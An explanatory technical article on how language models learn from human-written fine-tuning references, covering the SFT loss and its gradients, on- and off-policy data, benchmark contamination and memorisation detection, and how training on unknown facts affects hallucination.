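# Human-written reference responses as training data for language models: memorisation, distance from the model's own output, and errors

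## What a model learns from a reference response

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that already produces fluent text, collect prompts with a written answer to each, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Each written answer is called a reference response, or reference. In the early years of chat models, people wrote most of these references, and developers regarded a careful person's answer as the gold standard. Whether it deserves that standing depends on what the model learns from it, which depends as much on the model as on the text.

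### Prompts, references and their writers

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one ("jumps" might split into "jump" and "s"), and a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. The network gives each token a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. With a toy vocabulary of four words, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the computation.

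Pretraining on huge amounts of web text produces this ability. SFT comes next and uses pairs, each made up of a prompt (the text a user might send) and a reference. In one pair from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The reference works out 8 dozen, then 96 cookies, then 6 for each person. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had human workers write the set, told them to explain as much as possible and let them keep their own styles. The researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained a breaking error, based on how often workers agreed on the answers.

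Other prompts have no single right answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test wrote the references for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in the paper, and the supervised fine-tuning set had about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answers questions using a browser, usually had at least an undergraduate degree and spent around 15 minutes on each demonstration. Five of them supplied about half of all the data, so human-written data can largely reflect the habits of five people.

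Developers valued human-written answers partly because they had no alternative. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, humans were once the only source of good enough responses. That reason mostly no longer holds. Lambert thinks strong models now write better SFT responses than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. In *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course, Lambert adds that developers still need people for novel tasks in fields like healthcare and law. Developers also valued human-written answers because they trusted them to be correct. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, describe a common assumption that a more correct dataset trains a model better. But SFT also depends on the probabilities that the model already gives to the text, which correctness doesn't measure.

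### The loss and its gradient

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reference. The model's probability for the whole reference is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into something to reduce:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the reference tokens before position $t$. Each term is zero if the model gives the reference's token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum. At every position the model receives the reference's earlier tokens as context, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing.

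Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, $\exp(L/T)$. A perplexity of 64 is equivalent to choosing blindly among 64 equally likely tokens at each step. In teaching notes for the University of Edinburgh, Lascarides warns that perplexity depends on both the model and the text, so a low value may mean a good model or just an easy text. Here the starting model is held fixed, so perplexity ranks references by how predictable they are to that model.

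Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each adjustable quantity. It is easiest to see at the logits. Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$, and $y$ the reference's token at some position. Since $p_y = e^{z_y} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, the loss at that position is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiate with respect to $z_v$. The second term gives $e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is $p_v$ again. The first gives −1 for the reference token and 0 for every other. So

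$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's scores is the list of predicted probabilities minus a "one-hot" list, which has 1 at the reference token and 0 everywhere else. If the reference continues "So long and thanks for" with "all", the gradient is −0.56 for "all" and +0.33, +0.15 and +0.08 for "the", "your" and "that". Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of "all" and lowers the other three, lowering "the" the most because it is the most likely alternative. This happens even if "the" would have served just as well. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that SFT with one reference per prompt suppresses valid paraphrases along with errors.

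### Three tokens

Suppose a reference has three tokens, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.3 and 0.001.

| Probability $p$ of the reference token | Loss, $-\ln p$ | Share of the total loss | Push on its logit, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 15% | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 85% | 0.999 |

The total loss is 8.12 and the average 2.71, which makes the perplexity about 15. Without the last token it would be 1.8.

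The model learns almost nothing from the first token. The upward push on that token's logit is 0.01, and the downward pushes on the logits of all other tokens in the vocabulary total 0.01. A reference that the model has memorised consists almost entirely of tokens like this.

The third token accounts for 85% of the loss but only 58% of the combined size of the gradients on the three reference logits. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a token's weight under the standard loss as $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the token, so the weight can never exceed 1. A one-in-a-million token therefore has twice the loss of a one-in-a-thousand token (13.8 against 6.9) but almost the same gradient on its logit.

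The same push on the logits can require a large or a small change in the model's weights. Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient on the parameters is at least $\gamma(1-p)$ for some positive constant $\gamma$, assuming that small changes to the weights can move the logits in any direction. Because this is only a lower bound, it supports the general pattern that improbable tokens change a model more, but it doesn't guarantee that the less probable of two given tokens will do so.

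A long reference can have low perplexity even if it contains a token to which the model assigns a very low probability. If a reference has 200 tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 199 of them and 0.001 to the other, the perplexity is about 1.05. The reference looks like text the model could have written itself, but the one unlikely token accounts for more than three-quarters of the loss.

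### What the loss leaves out

The loss formula uses a token's probability but not the reason it was low. In the cookie problem, the token with probability 0.001 might be an unusual verb where the model would have written "divides", or an error, such as a 5 where the arithmetic gives 6. In another reference, it might be the name of a compound that the model has never seen and the developer wanted to teach. In each case, the loss is 6.91 and the gradient on the token's logit has a magnitude of 0.999.

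Some evidence suggests that most of the improbable tokens in reference answers are harmless differences in wording. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of a solution that stays correct when "determine" replaces "calculate", although another swap in the same example leads to a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues asked a strong model, Gemini 3 Pro, to sort the tokens of reference answers into those that carry the reasoning and those that are interchangeable style, then computed each token's probability under a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The reasoning tokens clustered at high probabilities, and most of the low-probability tokens were stylistic.

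I would not stretch that finding to material the model has never seen.

 

Li and colleagues measured the average probability of reference tokens before any fine-tuning. It was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, around 0.50 on medical reasoning, and around 0.01 on puzzles about letters drawn with keyboard characters. Nearly every token in the puzzles is improbable because the task is new to the models, so a developer who discarded improbable tokens as differences in style would also discard what the model needs to learn.

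A second quantity, entropy, helps somewhat. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability at a position and, as *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) points out, does not depend on which token the reference contains. High entropy tends to occur where many continuations would be acceptable. Low entropy together with a low probability for the reference's token means that the model strongly favours some other token. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a confident conflict and gives the example of an object that the model labels "ball" and the reference labels "truncated icosahedron". The reference may well be right in that case, but a typing error would also produce low entropy and a low probability. Entropy can distinguish a conflict from a gap in the model's knowledge, but it cannot show whether the model or the reference is correct.

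### On-policy and off-policy data

Human-written references, whatever their quality, do not come from the model being trained. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* calls such data off-policy, meaning that the target outputs come from an external source. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained. ("Policy" here means the model as a rule for choosing tokens.) Answers from a stronger model are also off-policy. Because training changes the model, samples from the starting model gradually become less on-policy. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "approximately on-policy" for samples that developers draw afresh at the start of each pass through the data.

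Thinking Machines compares off-policy learning to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but whose positions a novice will rarely reach. Teacher forcing creates the same gap because the model continues only the writer's text during training but has to continue its own in use, where an early mistake puts it in a context unlike those it trained on. Lambert cites a theoretical result from imitation learning that the accumulated loss can grow with the square of the sequence length, but treats it as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee.

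The distinction also shows up in what the SFT loss minimises. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the reference distribution, the probability that a writer given prompt $x$ produces response $y$. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, the average SFT loss over that distribution is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p_\theta(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)}_{\text{entropy of the references}} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_\theta(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)}$$

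The entropy term reflects how much writers' responses vary and does not depend on the model. Minimising the SFT loss therefore minimises the other term, the forward KL divergence from the reference distribution $q$ to the model. In practice, a dataset often has only one reference per prompt, so the model trains on a single sample from $q$ for each prompt.

Forward KL is large when the model assigns little probability to a region where the references have weight, and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that it goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero. The paper concludes from this that SFT fits the frequencies in the data and does not explicitly distinguish right from wrong. If one writer in fifty answers a prompt incorrectly, a model that fits the distribution perfectly will give that incorrect answer one time in fifty.

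The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\log\frac{p_\theta(y)}{q(y)}$$

The reverse KL divergence averages over the model's own outputs, so its gradient requires on-policy samples, as the derivation in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows. It penalises output that the references make improbable. Suppose writers use two good wordings equally often, and the model uses the first 99% of the time and the second 1%. The forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. If the model's use of the second wording drops to 0.01%, the forward divergence rises to 3.91, while the reverse levels off near 0.69. The forward divergence therefore penalises neglecting a wording that people use much more than the reverse does. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own samples, is related to the reverse divergence. Chen and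 colleagues show that its usual form, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, amounts to minimising a reverse KL towards a target distribution that the reward defines.

A model may have memorised a reference response before fine-tuning starts, which leaves little to learn from it. The reference may also state facts the model hasn't learned, or differ so much from the model's own output that training on it weakens other abilities. If the reference is wrong, training still moves the model towards it.

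## References the model has already memorised

GSM8K, the set that contains the cookie problem, has been on the public web since 2021. A model pretrained on web text after that may already have been trained on its problems and solutions before a developer fine-tunes it on them. Researchers call this overlap contamination. They mostly study it in tests, where it makes a model look more capable than it is, but training references get into pretraining data in the same ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the main ones. Web crawlers copy the repositories that hold a dataset, and blog posts and teaching materials repeat its problems with worked solutions. Instruction-tuning collections pick up similar questions and answers. Some developers also include test items on purpose to rank higher on leaderboards.

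Filters that look for shared strings of words miss paraphrases and translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the report on a family of open models from NVIDIA, describes a four-stage filter meant to catch those too. The filter removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data, but they matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked. Pretraining data is harder to clean. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested base models (models released before any chat training) on 20 benchmarks. Some reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the input. They conclude that nobody can assume a public base model is uncontaminated.

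Fine-tuning on a memorised reference is mostly wasted effort, because tokens that the model already expects produce almost no gradient. The small updates that remain make the model more certain when reciting that particular text, which is unlikely to help with a new problem. If half of a dataset is memorised, the model can learn much from only about half of the references the developer paid for.

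Training on a memorised reference may not even improve the model's recall of it. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned models at several learning rates, both on new data and on data the models had already seen in training. The models' confidence in the target text rose on new data, even at very high learning rates, but soon fell on familiar data, even with small updates. The researchers measured probabilities rather than skill, so the result supports the claim that little is left to learn but doesn't show how the training affects a model's mathematical ability.

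### Reciting a text, having seen it and finding it easy

A model has memorised a reference if, given the opening, it reproduces the rest word for word. A model can train on a text without memorising it, because pretraining corpora run to trillions of tokens and a model cannot recite most of what appeared there once. The model may still learn a lot from such a reference, so a developer who discarded every reference found in the pretraining corpus would lose useful training data.

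A text can also be easy for a model to predict even if the model hasn't seen it before. A model that can multiply will predict the "96" in "4 × 24 = 96" with near certainty, even in a newly written solution. Easy references produce little loss, as memorised ones do, but they don't inflate test scores, because the model can solve the problems. A model's mastery level is how often it answers a question correctly over repeated samples and differently worded prompts, so reciting one solution doesn't establish it.

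### The partial-prompt completion test

The most direct check for memorisation is to give the model the start of a text and see whether it produces the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with mathematics problems:

1. Cut each problem after the first 60% of its length and set the ending aside.
2. Give the model the opening as plain text, without instructions or chat formatting.
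3. Let it continue by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so that luck in sampling plays no part.
4. Compare the continuation with the real ending and count exact matches. A softer score, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order.
5. Repeat the test on problems that the model cannot have seen.

Given the opening of one problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the original question, about powers of 2, and solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question, about divisors.

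The researchers used MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems), two years of the American competition AIME, and a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from openings of three different lengths.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% given | 60% given | 40% given | Llama-3.1-8B, 80% given | 60% given | 40% given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
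| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, both scored 0%. Better mathematical ability is unlikely to explain Qwen's lead, since it should also have helped on LiveMathBench's newer problems. But LiveMathBench may have less predictable wording than MATH-500. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 make a fairer comparison because they come from the same competition and are closely matched in style, and the 2025 edition took place after the release of both models. Qwen completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025, though 30 problems is a small sample.

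The test can mislead when the model is given most of a problem. In the 80% columns, both models completed some AIME 2025 problems, presumably because only a short stock phrase was left to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) is about the false positives and false negatives that arise this way.

Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen answered 53.6% of problems correctly after seeing only 60% of each problem, while Llama answered 2.4%. This comparison is weak because Llama answered only 1.6% correctly under the same settings when it had the whole problem, so its low score doesn't show whether it had memorised the problems. The chat version of the same Llama model got 15% right from partial problems.

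Chat training can make the completion test miss memorised text. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32% of the problems, while the post-trained Qwen3-8B completed 5.8%. Post-training may have changed how the model continues a fragment without erasing the text, so a low completion rate in a chat model doesn't rule out memorisation.

All these figures are for problem statements, which the SFT loss usually leaves out. The relevant question for training is whether the model can recite the solution. Wu and colleagues noticed that Qwen's answers contained coherent reasoning and Python code that was never run. They took this as a sign that its training data included detailed solutions, but their exact-match scores cover only the problem text.

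To test directly whether a model has memorised a reference, a developer can give it the full prompt and the opening of the reference, then check whether it reproduces the next 50 tokens. A much shorter match would be weaker evidence, because a model can often predict a few tokens of a reference it has never seen. If its top choice had an independent 90% chance of matching an unseen reference at each position, it would reproduce the next 5 tokens 59% of the time and the next 50 tokens 0.5% of the time.

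The developer also needs a control set of references that the model cannot have seen, in the same style and on the same kind of problem, ideally by the same writers under the same instructions. If the model completes 30% of the dataset's references and 4% of the controls, the 26-point difference is a fair estimate of the share it has memorised. Without the control, the developer would mistake formulaic solutions for memorised ones.

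### Evidence from probabilities and samples

Many detection methods test only whether a text was in the training data, which is a weaker claim than that the model memorised it. The simplest method flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold, but it can't distinguish text the model has seen from text that is easy to predict. Refinements include Min-K%, which uses only the least probable tokens, and dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, which partly corrects for repetitive wording.

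These methods are forms of membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random training text higher than a random outside text, which is 0.5 for guessing. Early results looked promising, but the outside texts were often newer than the training texts, and simple word counts could tell old from new.

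Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) avoided this flaw in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* by using the Pile, a public pretraining corpus with a random split into training and held-out texts. They combined several scores and tested Pythia 6.9B, a model trained on the Pile. For arXiv papers, the AUROC was 0.50 on single sentences, 0.53 on paragraphs, 0.70 on whole documents and 0.94 on collections of 500 documents. For collections of that size, it was lower on Wikipedia (0.84) and on the forum HackerNews (0.71, with a very wide spread).

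One appearance among hundreds of billions of tokens changes a text's probability very little compared with the differences between texts. Averaging scores over many paragraphs cancels out those differences but keeps the small effect of training, so it helps only if training has some effect on individual paragraphs. If training raises a paragraph's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, and scores are independent and normally distributed, one paragraph gives an AUROC of 0.53 and the average of 500 gives 0.94.

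A single human-written reference is usually only a sentence or a paragraph long, which is too short for membership inference to reveal much about whether it was in the pretraining data. References used in earlier fine-tuning are easier to detect. Puerto and colleagues tested a copy of the small model Phi-2 that Puerto had earlier fine-tuned, with other co-authors, on question-answering data with written reasoning. The AUROC was 0.79 for single questions and 0.99 for sets of 20. A developer who starts from someone else's chat model therefore has a reasonable chance of detecting whether a set of references was in its SFT data, if comparable held-out references exist.

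Some models return text but no probabilities. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, used only the text. They gave the model the first half of a text, sampled 50 continuations in most experiments, and measured how much of the real second half consisted of word sequences that also appeared in a given continuation. The best match among the samples can serve as the score. This looser version of the completion test can detect a text that greedy decoding misses.

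On data used to fine-tune the TÜLU chat models, the coverage measure reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.85, and plain loss did better, at 0.77 to 0.92. The outside texts came from instruction datasets that TÜLU's developers had left out, so differences in style between datasets may explain part of both results. On a harder set of paired old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, coverage fell to between 0.55 and 0.64.

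Zawalski and colleagues judge whole datasets instead of single texts. Their method, CoDeC, relies on the fact that a few examples from an unfamiliar dataset usually help a model predict the next one, because they reveal its format and style. A model that trained on the dataset already has this information, and the examples may disrupt its recall. For each text $x_i$, the tester computes the average log-probability per token alone and again with another text from the same dataset placed before it. If $\Delta(x_i)$ is the second value minus the first, the contamination score over $N$ texts is

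$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

The score is the share of texts that became harder for the model to predict when an example was placed before them. About 100 texts are enough for a stable estimate. The score separated training datasets from others with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for loss, 78.5% for Min-K% and 89.6% for the compression method.

The comparison datasets were newer than the models' training data, so the near-perfect figure may partly reflect differences between the datasets themselves. In a second experiment without this weakness, the researchers fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, some previously unseen, and the score rose above 90% every time.

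They treat scores above 80% as a red flag. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, especially those whose examples have little in common, so a tester can interpret a middling score only by comparing it with other models' scores on the same data. A high score can also come from training on paraphrases or closely related data. It is still useful to a developer choosing references, because the model has probably already learned the dataset's style and format, but it doesn't identify which references the model can recite.

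### Post-training a contaminated model

Contamination can seem to fade and then return. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued pretraining four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. They made a clean version and a contaminated version of each model. For the contaminated version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions and answers from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of programming problems.

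The contaminated version's scores jumped soon after the exposure, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens the gap between the two versions had almost closed. The researchers then trained both versions further on the proper training sets, which contained no test items, using either SFT or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards the better ones. The clean references revived the recall of leaked answers to related questions, and the gap reopened to more than 2 points in every reported case except one (SFT of the smallest model on GSM8K), with a maximum of 4 points.

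Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the contaminated models on GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, a different programming test, to see whether the models had become better at mathematics and programming. After SFT, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, they also had an advantage on GSMPlus and HumanEval, though a smaller one. In mathematics, the difference between the leaked and unleaked tests grew with model size after SFT but shrank with model size after GRPO. Some of the GRPO gain on GSMPlus may still be recall of GSM8K problems. The gain on HumanEval is better evidence of skill because HumanEval isn't built from MBPP.

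The gaps are small relative to the noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and at accuracies around 50% the researchers' formula gives a margin of nearly 4 points either way on the difference between two models. That margin is probably too wide, because the formula treats the two scores as independent even though both models answer the same questions. But the formula also omits variation between training runs, which would widen it. A 2-point gap in one model could easily be chance, so the evidence for a real effect depends on how consistently the gap appears across models and tasks.

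Reinforcement learning on contaminated problems can produce much larger apparent gains. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with the problems in plain text and 50.6% in the official chat format. Training with random rewards raised its accuracy substantially, but most of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format, which brought the model to about the accuracy it already had on plain text. An SFT run that taught only the format could produce a similar rise.

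The researchers attribute the remaining effect of random rewards to recall. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement on them. This supports their explanation but doesn't quite settle it, because the new problems also had long decimal answers and needed a different kind of reward.

Keeping some test questions out of training doesn't fully protect against inflated scores. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment with MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. The researchers added reworded versions of some MuSR problems to an SFT dataset and trained three models on it. After ten epochs, or passes through the data, all three scored significantly higher on other, unseen MuSR problems than models trained without the additions. A developer needs a test from a different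 source to find out whether such a gain reflects a general skill.

### Memorisation caused by fine-tuning

During fine-tuning, a model may memorise references that were new to it at the start. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 samples per dataset, for up to eight epochs. They counted a sample as memorised if the model, given 12 to 20 tokens of it, reproduced the next 20. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before the model reached its best score on validation data, so stopping at the best score is often too late to prevent it. In the epoch before the model memorised a sample, its output usually already shared many sequences of four to six tokens with that sample. Stopping training when the average overlap passed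 a threshold reduced memorisation with little loss in performance.

That warning comes only after training has started. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, tried to predict from the starting model alone which texts it would memorise during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for one epoch on each of six datasets (web pages, books, mathematics, code, emails and chatbot conversations). Each run used a million sequences of 128 tokens. They counted a sequence as memorised if the fine-tuned model, given the sequence's first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly by greedy decoding.

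Some sequences pass this test before any fine-tuning because the starting model can already reproduce them. The researchers removed these sequences from their main analyses, since fine-tuning hadn't caused the memorisation. Otherwise, a predictor could score well just by recognising contamination from earlier training. They also removed near-duplicates when training and testing the predictor.

For each remaining sequence, they measured how much the text compresses, its perplexity under the starting model, and how unevenly the loss is spread across its tokens. They also measured the gradient size and how much the loss drops after a single training step on that sequence alone, undoing the step afterwards. They then trained a classifier on one fine-tuning run to learn which combinations of these features go with memorisation.

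Fine-tuning caused Pythia 1.4B to memorise between 0.015% of sequences (web pages) and 4.6% (emails). The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.90 on conversations to 0.999 on books. Most of its performance came from the loss and gradient features, while compressibility alone was a weak predictor. A classifier trained on one model's results had an average AUROC of 0.92 on another's.

Borkar and colleagues describe three routes to memorisation:

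- Some sequences start with a very low loss, below 0.1 per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.1. The starting model can almost recite them already, and they share a great deal of text with its pretraining data.
- Others start with a higher loss that falls unusually fast after one step. In web pages, books, mathematics and code, these made up 39% to 78% of the memorised sequences.
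- The rest start with a higher loss that falls slowly, and these are the hardest to predict. (The detailed analysis splits off a middle group whose loss falls at an ordinary rate.)

How familiar the starting model is with a text affects how quickly it learns it, but repetition within the fine-tuning data seems to determine whether it recites it. When the researchers compared sequences with similar starting losses and similar drops in loss, the memorised ones usually shared far more eight-token strings with the rest of the dataset. Among mathematics sequences whose loss dropped quickly, the median count was about 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others.

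The method works least well on conversations, which are the closest of the six datasets to SFT data. A developer who inspected the 1% of sequences that the classifier ranked highest would find 95% of the memorised web text but only 7% of the memorised conversations. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because fine-tuning made the model memorise about 4% of the conversations, and 1% of the data can hold at most a quarter of those. But inspecting the top 20% would still find only 56% of the memorised conversations. Removing the riskiest 10% of sequences before training Qwen2.5 1.5B cut memorisation from 0.86% to 0.01% on mathematics and from 4.87% to 2.90% on conversations.

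The experiments also used plain continuous text rather than prompts paired with references, so the rates may differ in SFT. For conversational references, deleting near-copies before training may be a simpler remedy. It could probably prevent much of the memorisation, because when the researchers left duplicates in the data, the number of copies and the compressibility of a text were enough to predict memorisation with an AUROC of about 0.95.

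## References with facts the model knows, half knows or does not know

A model can know a fact without being able to recite any text that states it. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as stored information that doesn't depend on the wording of the training text. For example, a model that knows Paris is the capital of France can use that fact in any wording.

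Human-written references contain names, dates and places, some of which will be new to the model. During SFT the model may learn these new facts, but it may also learn to give specific answers it has no basis for. Researchers had long suspected that this second effect causes hallucination, meaning fluent but false statements.

### Measuring mastery

Asking a model once is a poor test, because its answer varies with the wording of the prompt and with luck in sampling. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked each question many times. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions built from the Wikidata database. Their procedure for each question was:

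1. Build ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen solved questions of the same kind ahead of the question under test.
2. Take one greedy answer per prompt.
3. Sample 16 more answers per prompt, with some randomness.
4. Compare all 170 answers with the correct one and count exact matches.

The counts place the question in one of four categories.

| Category | Rule | Example | Correct answer | Some of the model's answers |
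|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Greedy: Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but a sampled one is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Greedy: Film director, Actor. Sampled: Musician, Journalist |
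| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas |

The question about Toledo District is MaybeKnown because the model's greedy answers included both "Punta Gorda", which is correct, and "Belmopan", which is wrong. A correct greedy answer rules out Unknown and WeaklyKnown, and a wrong one rules out HighlyKnown. If all ten greedy answers had been "Belmopan", the question would have been WeaklyKnown if any of the 160 sampled answers had been "Punta Gorda", and Unknown otherwise.

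About a third of the questions were Unknown to PaLM 2-S. The Unknown label seems reliable, since even after fine-tuning the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The Known labels are probably less reliable where a question has few plausible answers, because one of the 160 samples may be a lucky guess. Only 5% of the questions about which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those about where a person was born.

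Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, use a finer scale. They write each fact as 21 differently worded sentences with the ending missing, sample ten completions of each, and count synonyms of the answer, such as "USA", as correct. The mastery level depends on the share of the 210 completions that are correct. Level 0 means that none are correct, and levels 1 to 4 cover shares up to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

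### Learning unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share labelled Unknown. They tested each model when its accuracy on a development set peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, and again after 50 epochs, when it answered every training question correctly. The training and test questions shared no people, places or works, so a model could answer a test question only from what it knew before fine-tuning. The researchers therefore treated lower test accuracy as a sign of hallucination about facts the model used to know.

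Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown questions rose. The loss of Known questions could explain this by itself, since each Unknown question takes the place of a useful Known one in a set of fixed size. So the researchers also trained on each set with its Unknown questions deleted. Deleting them made almost no difference at the early stopping point, but after 50 epochs the models trained without them were much more accurate.

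The explanation lies in the order of learning. At the early stopping point, the models had learned most of the Known training answers but few of the Unknown ones. The Unknown answers took much longer, and test accuracy declined as the models learned them. A linear regression over all sets and epochs fits this well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

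Here $N$ is the size of the training set, and the two counts are the Known and Unknown questions that the model has learned to answer so far. In a half-Unknown set, learning all the Unknown answers should lower accuracy by 4.15 points. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points between the two stopping points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. Longer training alone can't explain this, because accuracy barely changed between the two points when the Unknown questions were absent. Learning Unknown answers also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question that the training sets left out, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3.

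### Guesses on unfamiliar questions

The regression describes what happens to facts the model knew. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ask what a fine-tuned model says when it doesn't know the answer. Their hypothesis starts from the loss. If nothing in the model links a question to its answer, the model can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best "blind guess" is the distribution $P$ that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

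$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} -\log P(y_i)$$

The solution is the frequency of each answer among those examples. If the answer is "London" in a third of the unfamiliar references, the blind guess gives London a probability of one third, whatever the question.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

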